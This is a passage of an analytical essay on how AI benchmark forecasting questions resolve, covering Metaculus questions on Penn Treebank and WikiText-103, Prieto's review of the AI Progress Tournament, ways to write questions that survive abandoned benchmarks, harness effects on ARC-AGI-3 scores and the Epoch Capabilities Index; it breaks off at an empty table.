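The forecast doesn't fit any of the three rules well. If outside text counted, GPT-2 had already beaten 39.6 less than four weeks after the question opened, and forecasters had the rest of the year to adjust. If it didn't count, forecasters had put more than three quarters of their probability on perplexities below 44.8, which nobody reached without outside text. Under the strictest rule, the record was 52.38 when the question opened. Reaching 39.6 would have taken an improvement of 0.40 bits per word, about seven times the previous year's gain, and the actual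 gain was 0.06 bits. Perhaps many forecasters entered a number in January and never returned. Perhaps they had different rules in mind, and the median fell between them.

So the outcome is a fair measure of how well one small network could learn from the benchmark's own text. It excludes GPT-2, the year's most important result on the same test. This question is not evidence that forecasters are too optimistic about AI, because its rules determined the outcome.

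### Two questions that never got an answer

In September 2021, Metaculus opened the Penn Treebank question for the end of 2024, and 18 forecasters took part. Metaculus annulled the question on 1 January 2025, the day it closed, and gave no reason in the result line. The closure of Papers With Code can't be the explanation, because the site stayed online until July 2025. An unchanged record would not normally be enough to annul a question either.

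The forecast is more informative than the outcome. The Metaculus median of 19.95 implied an improvement of only 0.04 bits per word on GPT-3's 20.5 over more than three years, whereas GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2 by 0.80 bits in 15 months. The median was sensible as a prediction that laboratories would probably stop reporting this test, though it would have been extremely pessimistic about capability. Neither public table has added a better score since, but forecasters who expected reporting to stop received no credit for it.

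Annulments can also distort later studies of forecasters' accuracy, because those studies normally include only questions that got an answer. If administrators annul questions on abandoned benchmarks more often than questions on active ones, the remaining questions would be mostly about benchmarks on which new records kept arriving. Forecasters would then seem to have underestimated progress more than they did. We can't tell from one annulled question how often this happens.

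In October 2020, Tamay asked directly which language benchmark would be the most popular in 2022. The question resolved as ambiguous in January 2023. Metaculus did not yet separate ambiguous questions from annulled ones, so the label doesn't show what went wrong.

Questions about popularity can sometimes be settled. Four days after the language question, Tamay (2020) asked the same thing about images in *Which image classification benchmark will be most popular*. Forecasters chose among numbered options. The median of 31 forecasters was 1.02, and the question resolved as option 1. The language question could not be settled, even though its median of 2.99 was also almost exactly on one option. One success and one failure are too few to show how often such questions would work.

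### One Billion Word and WikiText-103

Two Metaculus questions about the One Billion Word Benchmark did resolve. *What will the state-of-the-art language modelling performance on One Billion Word be* (2021) asked for the record in January 2022. The median forecast among 41 forecasters was 21.4, and the question resolved at 20.25. The second question asked for the record in February 2023 among models not trained on extra data. The median forecast was 21, and the result was again 20.25. Forecasters underestimated the improvement by only about 0.08 and 0.05 bits per word.

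The two questions had identical results, although only the second excluded extra data. A general model could have set the record for the first, but this was unlikely because GPT-2 had done badly on the benchmark and OpenAI had dropped it before testing GPT-3. The first question was therefore mostly open to specialist models in practice.

No better score was added to the record in the 13 months between the two dates, even though ChatGPT was released during that time. A reader who knew only the two outcomes would have concluded that language modelling had not improved.

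WikiText-103 followed the same pattern. Metaculus' *What will be the state-of-the-art language modelling performance* (2020) asked about the WikiText-103 record on several dates. The first two results were 15.8 for June 2021 and 14.8 for January 2022. The 15.8 score dated from 2020, so the first result covered a period without a new record. A separate question, for February 2023 and models without extra data, had a median forecast of 15.5 and resolved at 14.8, as the record had not improved again after January 2022.

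The training rules also confused forecasters. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Javier Prieto (2023) of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, analysed many of these forecasts and added notes on individual questions. His note on the January 2022 date explains that the fine print restricted how models could be trained, and that Papers With Code listed models that broke the restriction. Forecasters who looked up the record there, the obvious place to check, could find a score that did not count.

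Metaculus has scheduled the last resolution of the WikiText-103 question for 13 December 2026. Forecasting closed in February 2025 with a median perplexity of 9.14 and quartiles of 6.84 and 11.8. Going from 14.8 to 9.14 would lower the loss by 0.70 bits per word, more than seven times as much as the step from 15.8 to 14.8.

If the training restriction applies as before, this forecast looks much too optimistic. On Papers With Code 2, a community site built on the old archive, the page *Language Modelling on WikiText-103* lists a best score of 13.11 without extra data, which a combination of several models achieved in November 2023. That score is on the development set, and the best models on NLP-progress mostly score half a point to a point worse on the test set than on the development set. Unless someone has published a far better result since, the record will be worse than even the forecasters'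 upper quartile. A large model trained on the web might well reach the predicted range, but the restriction would exclude it, so the forecasters could receive a poor score even if they were right about what models can do.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

Prieto found that records usually turned out better than forecast. If abandonment were the main influence on these questions, records should usually have turned out worse, because missing results can only hold a record back. Open Philanthropy had commissioned the tournament in 2019. It had prize money and 111 questions about benchmarks, computing power, numbers of papers and economic indicators, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023.

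For each of these, Prieto took Metaculus' own aggregate forecast at the time the question closed and calculated the percentile at which the result fell. He reversed the scale for perplexity, so that a high percentile always meant faster progress than expected. If forecasts are unbiased, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Across all 69 questions, they were consistent with that. But when he separated the questions by category, he found that progress on benchmarks had been faster than forecast, while computing power and the number of papers had grown more slowly. Economic indicators were also slightly lower than forecast, but chance could explain the difference.

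For 15 of the 32 benchmark questions in Prieto's data, the result fell in the most optimistic quarter of the forecast. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, about eight would have.

However, most of the underestimates were in computer vision. Of the 19 vision questions, 15 had a clearly better result than the median forecast and three had a worse one. Of the 11 language questions, five had a better result, three had a worse one and three ended almost exactly on the median. (The other two questions were about a video game.) Four of the five better language results came from only two scores, because 20.25 settled both One Billion Word questions and 14.8 settled two of the WikiText-103 questions. Prieto's significance tests treat the questions as independent, so they overstate the strength of the evidence.

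Eight benchmarks had questions for February 2023 as well as for an earlier date:

| Benchmark and task | Earlier record | Record in Feb 2023 | Median forecast for Feb 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Billion Word, predicting text (lower is better) | 20.25 (Jan 2022) | 20.25 | 21.22 |
| WikiText-103, predicting text (lower is better) | 14.80 (Jan 2022) | 14.80 | 15.73 |
| SQuAD2.0, answering questions about a passage | 90.94 (Jan 2022) | 90.94 | 91.85 |
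| WikiSQL, turning questions into database queries | 87.80 (June 2021) | 87.80 | 91.60 |
| COCO, finding objects in images | 63.3 (Jan 2022) | 65.4 | 63.49 |
| PASCAL-Context, labelling parts of images | 60.5 (June 2021) | 68.87 | 63.56 |
| Cityscapes, labelling street scenes | 84.4 (Jan 2022) | 84.4 | 84.00 |
| miniImageNet, recognising objects from one example | 84.81 (Jan 2022) | 86.11 | 89.93 |

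(The forecasts are from Metaculus' own aggregate, so they differ slightly from the community medians above. Several of the 2023 questions also excluded extra training data.)

None of the four language records changed, while three of the four vision records did. Language models are unlikely to have stopped improving while image models continued. The exclusion of general models is a likely reason the One Billion Word and WikiText-103 records stood. SQuAD2.0 may have been close to its ceiling, since the best model already answered about 91% of the questions exactly right. Metaculus' *What will the highest Exact Match rate of the best-performing model*, which also covered SQuAD2.0, had a median forecast of 91.9 for the end of 2022 and resolved at 90.9. For WikiSQL, we can't tell from these scores whether models had reached the ceiling or researchers had moved to other tests. To find out, we would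 need to check which models had been run on it after 2021, and whether the remaining errors came from the models or from the test itself.

Forecasting on the 2023 questions closed in the spring of 2021. The records on Cityscapes and One Billion Word improved over the following months and then stayed flat for a year, but the early improvement was enough to beat the forecasts. A record can therefore improve faster than forecast over two years even if researchers largely ignore the benchmark in the second year.

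### Surprising models or surprising papers

Prieto's notes on the largest misses suggest that some of the vision forecasts misjudged what would be published more than what models could do. For COCO in June 2021, forecasters expected almost no change from the existing record, but a new paper beat it about a month after forecasting closed. Prieto saw nothing unusual about the size of the jump on the long-run chart. He describes PASCAL-Context in June 2021 as a similar case, in which forecasters moved their predictions closer to the existing record as time passed without new results.

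The same thing happened with an index that combined several image classification benchmarks. The early forecast was close to the eventual value of 120.87, but it had declined to 115.47 by the time the question closed. Prieto thinks forecasters read too much into the lack of new results. He adds that over a few months, the dates of big conferences can affect the answer to such a question more than progress does. In these cases, forecasters could have judged models' abilities correctly and still lost points because they misjudged when the next paper would appear.

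The description of the Cityscapes question for June 2021 implied an existing record that did not match the one on Papers With Code. The community prediction stayed below the Papers With Code record the whole time the question was open, and Prieto could not explain why. Forecasters who underestimate a score that is already public are mistaken about the current record, so their error does not show whether they underestimate progress.

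Other misses are too large for these explanations. A year ahead, forecasters expected a COCO score of 58.86 for January 2022, and the result was 63.3. Nearly two years ahead, they expected a PASCAL-Context score of 63.56 for February 2023, and the result was 68.87. Vision researchers were still using both benchmarks and improving their models on them. These are the tournament's best examples of capability improving faster than forecasters expected, at least on the tasks tested.

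Accuracy scores also indicate how much the outcomes depended on reporting. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which is zero for a forecast spread evenly over the permitted range and rises with the probability that a forecast assigns near the actual result. The average over the 69 questions was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on Metaculus. Four questions in the tournament scored above 5, and no other scored above 2.6. Two were about the video game Montezuma's Revenge, one was about WikiSQL and one was about WikiText-103. In each, forecasters had put much of their probability on or very near the existing record, and no one reported a better result.

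Those four questions supplied about half of the tournament's net total. Prieto cautions that the Montezuma's Revenge figures are somewhat artificial, because the result matched the lower end of the permitted range. But the WikiSQL and WikiText-103 scores are almost as high. Much of the forecasters' measured skill therefore came from correctly predicting that no new results would enter a table within a few months. This is a real skill, but it does little to help someone who wants to know how capable models will be.

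### Compute and papers

The overestimates outside benchmarks are no easier to interpret. The largest relative error was on graphics chip performance per dollar. Forecasters expected 68.8 points per dollar in January 2022, and the result was 23.2. Prieto blames a price spike, which he attributes mainly to supply problems and cryptocurrency mining. He also doubts that the questions about the world's top supercomputers are very informative about AI, because researchers mostly use those machines for numerical simulations.

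A question about the largest amount of computation used to train an AI system has the same weakness as a benchmark record, because outsiders can count only training runs that a developer has disclosed or that they can estimate. The median forecast for February 2023 was about 57,000 petaFLOPS-days, and the recorded result was about 32,000. (One petaFLOPS-day is a quadrillion calculations per second, kept up for a day.) OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and has not published how much computation it used, but the training run was very probably complete by February. If it was larger than any earlier run, as outsiders generally believe, the true maximum was higher than the recorded one, and forecasters may not have overestimated it.

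Disclosure has not become more complete since then. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones from public records and found that the planned analysis needed strong extra assumptions. In a selection of 62 AI systems, all 35 downloadable ones had a public estimate of training compute, but 19 of the 27 closed ones did not, including every closed system from 2026. Costa argues that the missing figures should not be treated as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the kind of release and the date. The selection is not a complete list, so the shares may differ across the industry. Still, a forecast about the largest known training run is also a forecast about what companies will disclose.

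Counts of papers depend less on disclosure, since researchers choose to post their work. Forecasters expected about 9,600 new papers on natural language processing between January 2021 and January 2022, but 8,066 appeared. Prieto writes that they had predicted continued exponential growth. But the number of papers measures research activity, and the best models can improve faster even when fewer papers appear than expected.

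Prieto considered the interpretation that AI was advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged behind, but he had doubts about it. He wrote that nobody else had checked his results thoroughly, and that most of the forecasts came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. Earlier evidence was also less clear. A 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak signs that forecasters expected progress to be faster than it was. Prieto found no bias in either direction among the 34 resolved questions in an earlier series, which leading forecasters and AI safety experts answered on a separate part of Metaculus.

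### MATH and MMLU

Forecasts on two newer tests, MATH and MMLU, give better evidence that capability can decide the outcome of a forecast question. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students, and MMLU is the multiple-choice knowledge test. When MATH appeared in January 2021, the best model solved about 7% of its problems, while the computer science students its creators tested solved between 40% and 90%.

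In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted future scores on both tests. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that progress on them was much faster than predicted. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, and AI experts underestimated it even more.

Scores were higher than expected most plausibly because models improved faster than forecasters predicted, although leaked test items and tuning to the tests may have added to the scores. Missing results can't explain the gap, because if some laboratories kept their best scores private, the true underestimate was even larger. A surprise about publication, like the one on COCO, is also a less likely explanation. Both tests were new and suited the general language models that laboratories were building, so forecasters had little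 reason to expect few published results. By the second contest, they had also seen how far off the first forecasts were.

These contests don't show that benchmark forecasts are generally too low. Steinhardt chose difficult tests on which models had a lot of room to improve, and a different selection could have produced a different result. The forecasts also covered a period when laboratories still wanted to report these scores. By 2026, none of the four frontier developers in Agarwal and Jain's survey reported an MMLU score. If Steinhardt had asked in 2021 about the MMLU record for 2026, and resolved the question from that survey, the outcome would have left out the strongest models.

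## Writing a question that survives its benchmark

Question writers call it a "trivial pathway" when the outcome of a benchmark question depends mainly on whether anyone publishes a result. *Best practices for question writing*, a page from a guide for AI forecasters, gives the example of asking when a program without built-in knowledge will be superhuman at the video game Angry Birds. Few people seem interested in the game's yearly AI competition, so the answer depends on whether somebody with enough money and skill decides to try, and hardly at all on how difficult the game is. A writer can either make it more likely that someone will publish a result or word the question so that its answer doesn't depend on that likelihood, but both approaches have drawbacks.

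### Naming an evaluator

The most direct fix is to name an organisation that will run the best available model at the deadline and publish the score. In the invented example of fast and slow progress, the two expected records differed by only 0.2 points when the chance of a score being reported was 0.1. With a reliable evaluator, that chance is close to 1 and the difference is close to the full 2 points, so the forecast is again about capability.

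Under Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist*, the outcome should almost always come from a third party's publication or from the administrators' own judgment. If an evaluator runs the benchmark and publishes the score, an administrator only has to look it up, which fits within the 15-minute limit. Metaculus can also appoint a Resolution Council, a person or group with authority to decide the outcome, but it reserves these for questions that might be in the top 1% by impact.

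Somebody has to pay to run the benchmark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of testing one new model on a set of puzzle games at roughly $17,000 to $50,000, depending on the settings. A Penn Treebank run would be far cheaper, because the model only has to read about 82,000 words. But if a question has a distant deadline, somebody has to set the money aside years ahead, and the evaluator has to still exist when the deadline arrives.

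The question also needs a rule for choosing the "best available model". In a survey by the website AI Digest, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. One question concerned RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13, achieved by Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 could plausibly have scored higher if someone had tested them. If so, the forecast was too low.

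A cheaper alternative is to ask a panel of experts whether an existing model *would* reach a certain score if somebody ran it. *Long list of AI questions* words many of its questions this way, but warns that it works only if a panel is willing to put in the effort to reach a subjective judgment. A panel could reasonably decide whether today's best model would beat a perplexity of 20.5. It would be much less reliable at judging whether the score would be 10 or 12, and forecasters would be predicting the experts' opinions.

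### Making the forecast conditional on a result

If nobody will pay for a run, the writer can ask what the score will be *if* someone publishes a comparable result by the deadline. If no result appears, the platform annuls the question and scores no forecasts, as Metaculus does with conditional questions whose condition fails. This prevents the old record from becoming the answer by default. However, if the chance of a result being reported is 0.1, the platform would annul nine in ten such questions, so forecasters would have little reason to work on them.

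The answer can also be biased if the chance of a report depends on the score. Take the earlier case in which the attainable perplexity is 10 under fast progress and 12 under slow progress, and laboratories stay silent with probability 0.9 and 0.6 respectively. If the two speeds are equally likely, the average attainable score is 11. But a result appears with probability 0.1 under fast progress and 0.4 under slow progress, so when there is a result, the probability of slow progress is 80%. A forecaster who knew all this would correctly answer

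0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6

A reader who took 11.6 as a forecast of capability would expect less progress than the forecaster does. In general,

average score given a report − average attainable score = covariance of attainable score and reporting chance ÷ average reporting chance

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Dividing the covariance here, 0.15, by the average reporting chance, 0.25, gives the bias of 0.6 points. If laboratories were equally likely to report any score, the covariance and the bias would be zero. The bias is also small on a busy benchmark, where reporting chances of 0.8 and 0.95 would make it less than 0.1 points. Conditional questions therefore tend to work worst on neglected benchmarks, the ones that most need repair.

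An informal poll at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, gives an idea of how much the condition can matter. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Nikola, who writes as a member of METR's staff, asked colleagues what the horizon would be at the end of 2026, conditional on METR reporting a measure analogous to its current one. On average, they gave a 68% probability that it would be above 16 hours and 29% that it would be above 32. Ten people answered one question and 12 the other. They put the chance that METR would report such a measure at only about 60%, because it did not have enough tasks longer than 8 hours.

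Multiplying 68% by 60% gives a 41% probability that METR reports a horizon above 16 hours. In the remaining 40% of cases, METR reports nothing comparable, and the best model's horizon could be above or below 16 hours. The staff's answers are therefore compatible with any probability from 41% to 81% that the best model's horizon will exceed 16 hours, whether or not METR can measure it. For 32 hours, the range is 17% to 57%. The unconditional probabilities are probably higher than 68% and 29%, because a shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem when models are better.

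### Asking two questions

This calculation is possible because Nikola asked about the reporting chance as well as the horizon. Question writers can likewise ask whether anyone will publish an eligible result by the deadline and, separately, what the score will be if someone does. The first question can be resolved even if people have stopped using the benchmark. On the annulled Penn Treebank question, one forecaster might have entered a number near 20 because they expected no one to publish a result, and another because they expected little progress. Two separate questions would have let them record these different expectations.

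The AI Digest survey also included a question on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. The median forecast was 62%, and the result was 82%. Epoch AI read the forecasters' few dozen explanations and found that many expected laboratories to avoid reporting high scores because they might attract scrutiny. Others had failed to extrapolate existing trends. Because each forecaster gave only one number, nobody can tell how much of the 20-point error came from misjudging the laboratories' willingness to publish.

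Asking two questions also divides forecasters' attention, and the original Penn Treebank question attracted only 18 people. Conditional pairs on Metaculus can link only yes-or-no questions, so the writer would have to ask about thresholds instead of the score itself, such as whether it will be below 12. Asking separately lets a reader work out how large the bias in the second answer could be, but doesn't remove it.

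### Successors, unofficial runs and shorter deadlines

Researchers often leave a benchmark for a harder version of the same test, so a question writer can name the successor in advance or describe what would qualify. The Manifold prediction market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* switches to an updated set of METR tasks if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. Another Manifold market, *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?*, may instead end without an answer if METR stops publishing a headline figure and changes its tests substantially. People could still disagree about what counts as "clear" in the first market or "substantial" in the second.

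A successor clause works better for questions about a rate of change than for questions about a level. If every horizon were 20% longer on the new tasks, the doubling time would stay the same, but a forecast of the longest horizon would be off by 20%. Perplexities on different texts don't even differ by a constant factor, as GPT-2's opposite results on the Penn Treebank and the One Billion Word Benchmark showed.

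If a question has no such clause, the administrators have to decide. Metaculus assumes that a question is about the true answer, not what the named source reports, unless the author stresses otherwise. It advises authors who want the true answer to list fallback sources. Sometimes no fallback exists. One question in the AI Digest survey was whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from persuasive models from "medium" to "high". OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025, so the question ended without an answer.

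Counting unofficial runs is an easy way to raise the reporting chance, because a student with a downloadable model can then set the record. But different testers get different scores. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's own score for its o3 model was about 24%, while the best score in Epoch AI's tests of o3 was 18.7%. The survey gave forecasters OpenAI's figure as the starting point but used Epoch's figure of 40.7% as the result, which makes the year's gain look like 17 points instead of 22. A record is also the best of many attempts, so with more testers, it is more likely to come from a lucky run or a faulty script. The writer could require a second group to reproduce the score, though this would lower the reporting chance again.

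A shorter deadline gives researchers less time to abandon the benchmark. If a benchmark has an 80% chance of staying in use each year, it has a 41% chance of lasting four years. The AI Digest survey looked about a year ahead, and scores on all five of its benchmarks had improved by the end. Even so, OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July, and about a tenth of the tasks in this test of simple computer use rely on live data from the web. Epoch AI warns that this makes scores hard to compare over time.

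Forecasters also learn less about long-run progress from short questions, and the date of a conference can matter more to the answer, as Prieto found. Short questions are most useful when their answers bear on a larger question. In *Conditional Trees*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way to find such questions by having experts build simplified networks of them, using the debate over AI risk as a case study. Before a benchmark question opens, its writer can run a similar check by working out how much each possible answer would change a reader's mind. If the chance that a result is reported is 0.1 at both speeds of progress, the answer would leave the reader's mind unchanged nine times out of ten.

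### One benchmark name, several scores

Even on a benchmark that everyone uses, a model's score depends partly on the harness, the program that connects the model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model must work out without instructions. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, published results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed.

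| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A question about Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 therefore had 12 possible answers on the same day, from 17.5% to 99.9%. The two harnesses measure different things, so taking the best score doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses.

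OpenAI had drawn attention to the problem in July with *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept the model's reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but it also used these settings in its own products. The model's official score was 7.8%. When Astra appeared, many reports compared its 99.9% with that 7.8%. The news site TNW published one of them, and later explained in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that the figures came from different harnesses. That comparison gives a gain of 92 points, but the gain on the Standard harness was 55 points.

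FrontierMath shows that the test items can change too. In January 2026 Epoch AI found faults affecting two problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, and adjusted several models' scores, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. By May, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version came out on 12 June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 Tier 4 problems that were corrected and seven that were removed, which reduced the set from 50 to 43. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50, and Epoch had changed or removed none of those 20, its score would rise from 40% to 46.5% without any change in the model.

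A writer could avoid this by specifying the old version, but evaluators have little reason to run new models on a version with known errors, so the question could end up relying on an abandoned benchmark. It is better to follow the maintainers' current version and have the evaluator run an older model on it too, so that both models are compared on the same items under the same conditions.

A forecast question needs to specify the testing conditions in as much detail as the test items. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI specifies the instructions to the model, the software it can use, a limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem, and when the model has to submit an answer. The question can refer to a published protocol like this one, as long as it also covers what happens if the protocol changes.

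### The Penn Treebank question, rewritten

The title of the question that Metaculus annulled did not mention outside training data or dynamic evaluation. Here is a version for the end of 2028, with the main rules in the title:

*What will be the lowest word-level perplexity on the Penn Treebank test set among downloadable models, with outside training data allowed and no dynamic evaluation, on 31 December 2028?*

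1. The evaluator tests the ten highest-ranked downloadable models on a public index that the question names. If a developer has also released the version from before chat training, the evaluator tests both and counts the lower perplexity.
2. Developers may train on any text except the test set. The evaluator excludes a model if it completes test sentences word for word much more often than sentences from similar newspaper articles outside the benchmark. The question states the threshold.
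3. The evaluator uses the standard copy of the text in its original order and gives every model the same number of preceding words. A program published before the question opens undoes artefacts such as detached punctuation. The models' parameters stay fixed during the test.
4. The evaluator calculates perplexity per word of the standard copy, not per word fragment.
5. The evaluator also runs the largest GPT-2 in the same way and publishes its score.
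6. A named organisation runs the tests in January 2029 with money set aside when the question opens. A second organisation takes over if the first cannot. Nobody who works on the tests may forecast.
7. If neither organisation publishes a result by 31 March 2029, the administrators annul the question. They do not use the old record of 20.5.

A companion question is whether anyone other than the evaluators will publish a perplexity below 20.5 by the end of 2028. The same rules apply, except that any model counts, including closed ones. The question resolves as "no" if nobody does, so forecasters who expect researchers to keep ignoring the benchmark can still get credit for being right.

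The fourth rule prevents the error that made BERT-Large-CAS look better than it was. At 1.1 fragments per word, that error would turn a perplexity of 12 into 9.6. The fifth rule lets the evaluator check the set-up against the 35.76 that OpenAI reported for the same GPT-2 model. If the evaluator gets 40, a reader should compare the new models with 40 rather than 35.76.

Annulment is much less harmful here than in an ordinary conditional question because the events that might stop an evaluator from reporting, such as running out of money or closing down, have little to do with how well the models would have scored. The covariance between the score and the chance that it is reported should therefore be close to zero, and so should the bias. The main question leaves out closed models because this might not hold for them. Outsiders often can't get the probabilities needed to test them, and if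 developers could choose whether to cooperate, their choice might depend on the score.

Leaving out closed models means that the answer could be much worse (higher) than the best attainable score. If the best closed model would get 9 and the best downloadable one 12, the answer would be 12. The gap between closed and downloadable models could also change while the question is open, so the measured improvement would partly reflect which models developers choose to make downloadable. The leakage check can also miss models that benefit from having seen the test text but can't recite it.

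A better score also wouldn't measure what the models can do besides predict old newspaper stories. Lowering perplexity from 20.5 to 12 would save 0.77 bits per word, but nobody knows how much better a model with that score would be at programming or research.

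## Measures that outlast a single benchmark

Even with a paid evaluator, the rewritten Penn Treebank question would track only one skill on one old text. Forecasters could instead use a scale that links many benchmarks, the length of tasks that models can complete, or how well models predict newly written text. None of these depends on a particular set of test items staying in use. But somebody still has to run the newest models, so for each measure we need to ask who would do that and what might stop them.

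### Linking benchmarks through shared models

A linked scale is a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, using models tested on more than one of them to connect the benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted one to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Google DeepMind paid for the work. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

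The method is close to item response theory, which education researchers use to compare students who took different exams. Each model has one number, its ability. Each benchmark has two: its difficulty, which is the ability at which a model would score 50%, and its slope, which is how quickly scores rise around that point. The formula is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

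Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes: 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML (from 39% to 59%) and 47 on ARC-AGI (from 25% to 72%). The same improvement therefore looks more than twice as large on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

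A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the reported ones. In the following invented example, which is small enough to solve by hand, both benchmarks have a slope of 1.

| Model | Old benchmark | New benchmark | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not run | 0 |
| B | 90% | 10% | 2.2 |
| C | not run | 50% | 4.4 |

Only differences between abilities and difficulties affect the scores, so we can set the old benchmark's difficulty to 0. Model A scores 50% on it, so A's ability is also 0. B scores 90% on it, which by the formula puts B's ability 2.2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, at 2.2. B scores 10% on the new benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2.2 units above B's ability, at 4.4. C scores 50% on the new benchmark, so C's ability is also 4.4.

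The step from B to C is as large as the step from A to B, although nobody ran C on the old benchmark. The series can continue after laboratories drop that benchmark. Someone who followed only the old benchmark would have seen its record stop at 90%.

Without B, no model has taken both tests. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark and C scores 50% on the new one. C's ability equals the new benchmark's difficulty, but that difficulty could be 4.4, 1 or −3, and each value fits the scores perfectly, so we can't tell whether C is better than A. Ho and colleagues' fit includes a mild penalty on large values, so a program might still print an ability for C, but the number would come from the penalty instead of the scores.

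One shared model is enough here only because we assumed the slopes. If the new benchmark's slope were 2, the same scores would put C at 3.3, and the step from B to C would be half the step from A to B. We could calculate the slope if a second model had scores on both tests. Real scores are also noisy, so Ho and colleagues kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks.

According to a third-party summary titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch's program for internal use and added hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few results connect those benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values can't be compared directly with Epoch's.

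### What the index still depends on

According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the index uses 59 benchmarks and covers 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself and takes 32 from outside leaderboards. The other 14 are mostly older tests, such as MMLU, with scores from developers' reports. With this many benchmarks, removing a few changes the measured trend little. Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random and refitted the scale 100 times. The median rate of improvement at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the full data, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64.

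Pooling benchmarks helps less when laboratories neglect all of them. Suppose a new model has an independent 30% chance of being scored on each of 20 benchmarks. It then has an 89% chance of getting at least four scores. If the chance per benchmark is only 10%, the chance of at least four scores falls to 13%, only slightly above the chance of a score on a single benchmark. Scores also don't go missing independently, because a developer that keeps a model private withholds all its scores at once.

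The tests that Epoch runs itself are therefore the most valuable part of the index for a forecaster. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that developers may publish only their best scores, but that Epoch's own results and those of independent leaderboards appear whatever the outcome. Whether Epoch's tests produce a score for a model depends more on Epoch's money and access than on what is fashionable among researchers. Epoch also gives priority to frontier models, as it explains in the discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. But the top of the index is still only the highest published value, which will be too low if Epoch can't test the best model.

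Popularity also affects which tests enter the index, because Epoch looks for benchmarks that are widely used, as well as diverse, economically valuable and unsaturated. The selection matters because a single ability number leaves out each model's particular strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better than their abilities predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. If programming tests become popular and Epoch adds several, models that are good at programming will rise on the index. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also roughly double its weight, since each benchmark counts as one result in the fit.

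Ho and colleagues checked whether the benchmarks that developers like to report overstate models' abilities. They compared nine recent benchmarks for which at least one major developer had published a score with ten for which none had. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two and a half months of progress at the measured rate. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 19 benchmarks, the check could easily have missed a moderate bias.

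The supply of suitable tests also limits the index. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after corrections for guessing and for known errors in the tests. Scores outside that range give little information, because models of very different ability can all score close to 0% or 100%. Epoch would therefore leave out a model that scored 95% on every benchmark until somebody built harder ones. Ho and colleagues also think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

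The index also cannot extend the Penn Treebank record. It uses only scores on a scale from 0 to 1, so it excludes perplexity, and it omits models released before 2023, such as GPT-3.

### Old values change

A published perplexity never changes, but a model's place on a linked scale can change even if nobody tests it again. Each new result alters the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which alters the ability of every model that took it. Ho and colleagues' main analysis used data from 2023 onwards. They then added about 100 earlier results and refitted the scale:

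| Model | Ability, data from 2023 onwards | Ability, earlier data added |
|---|---|---|
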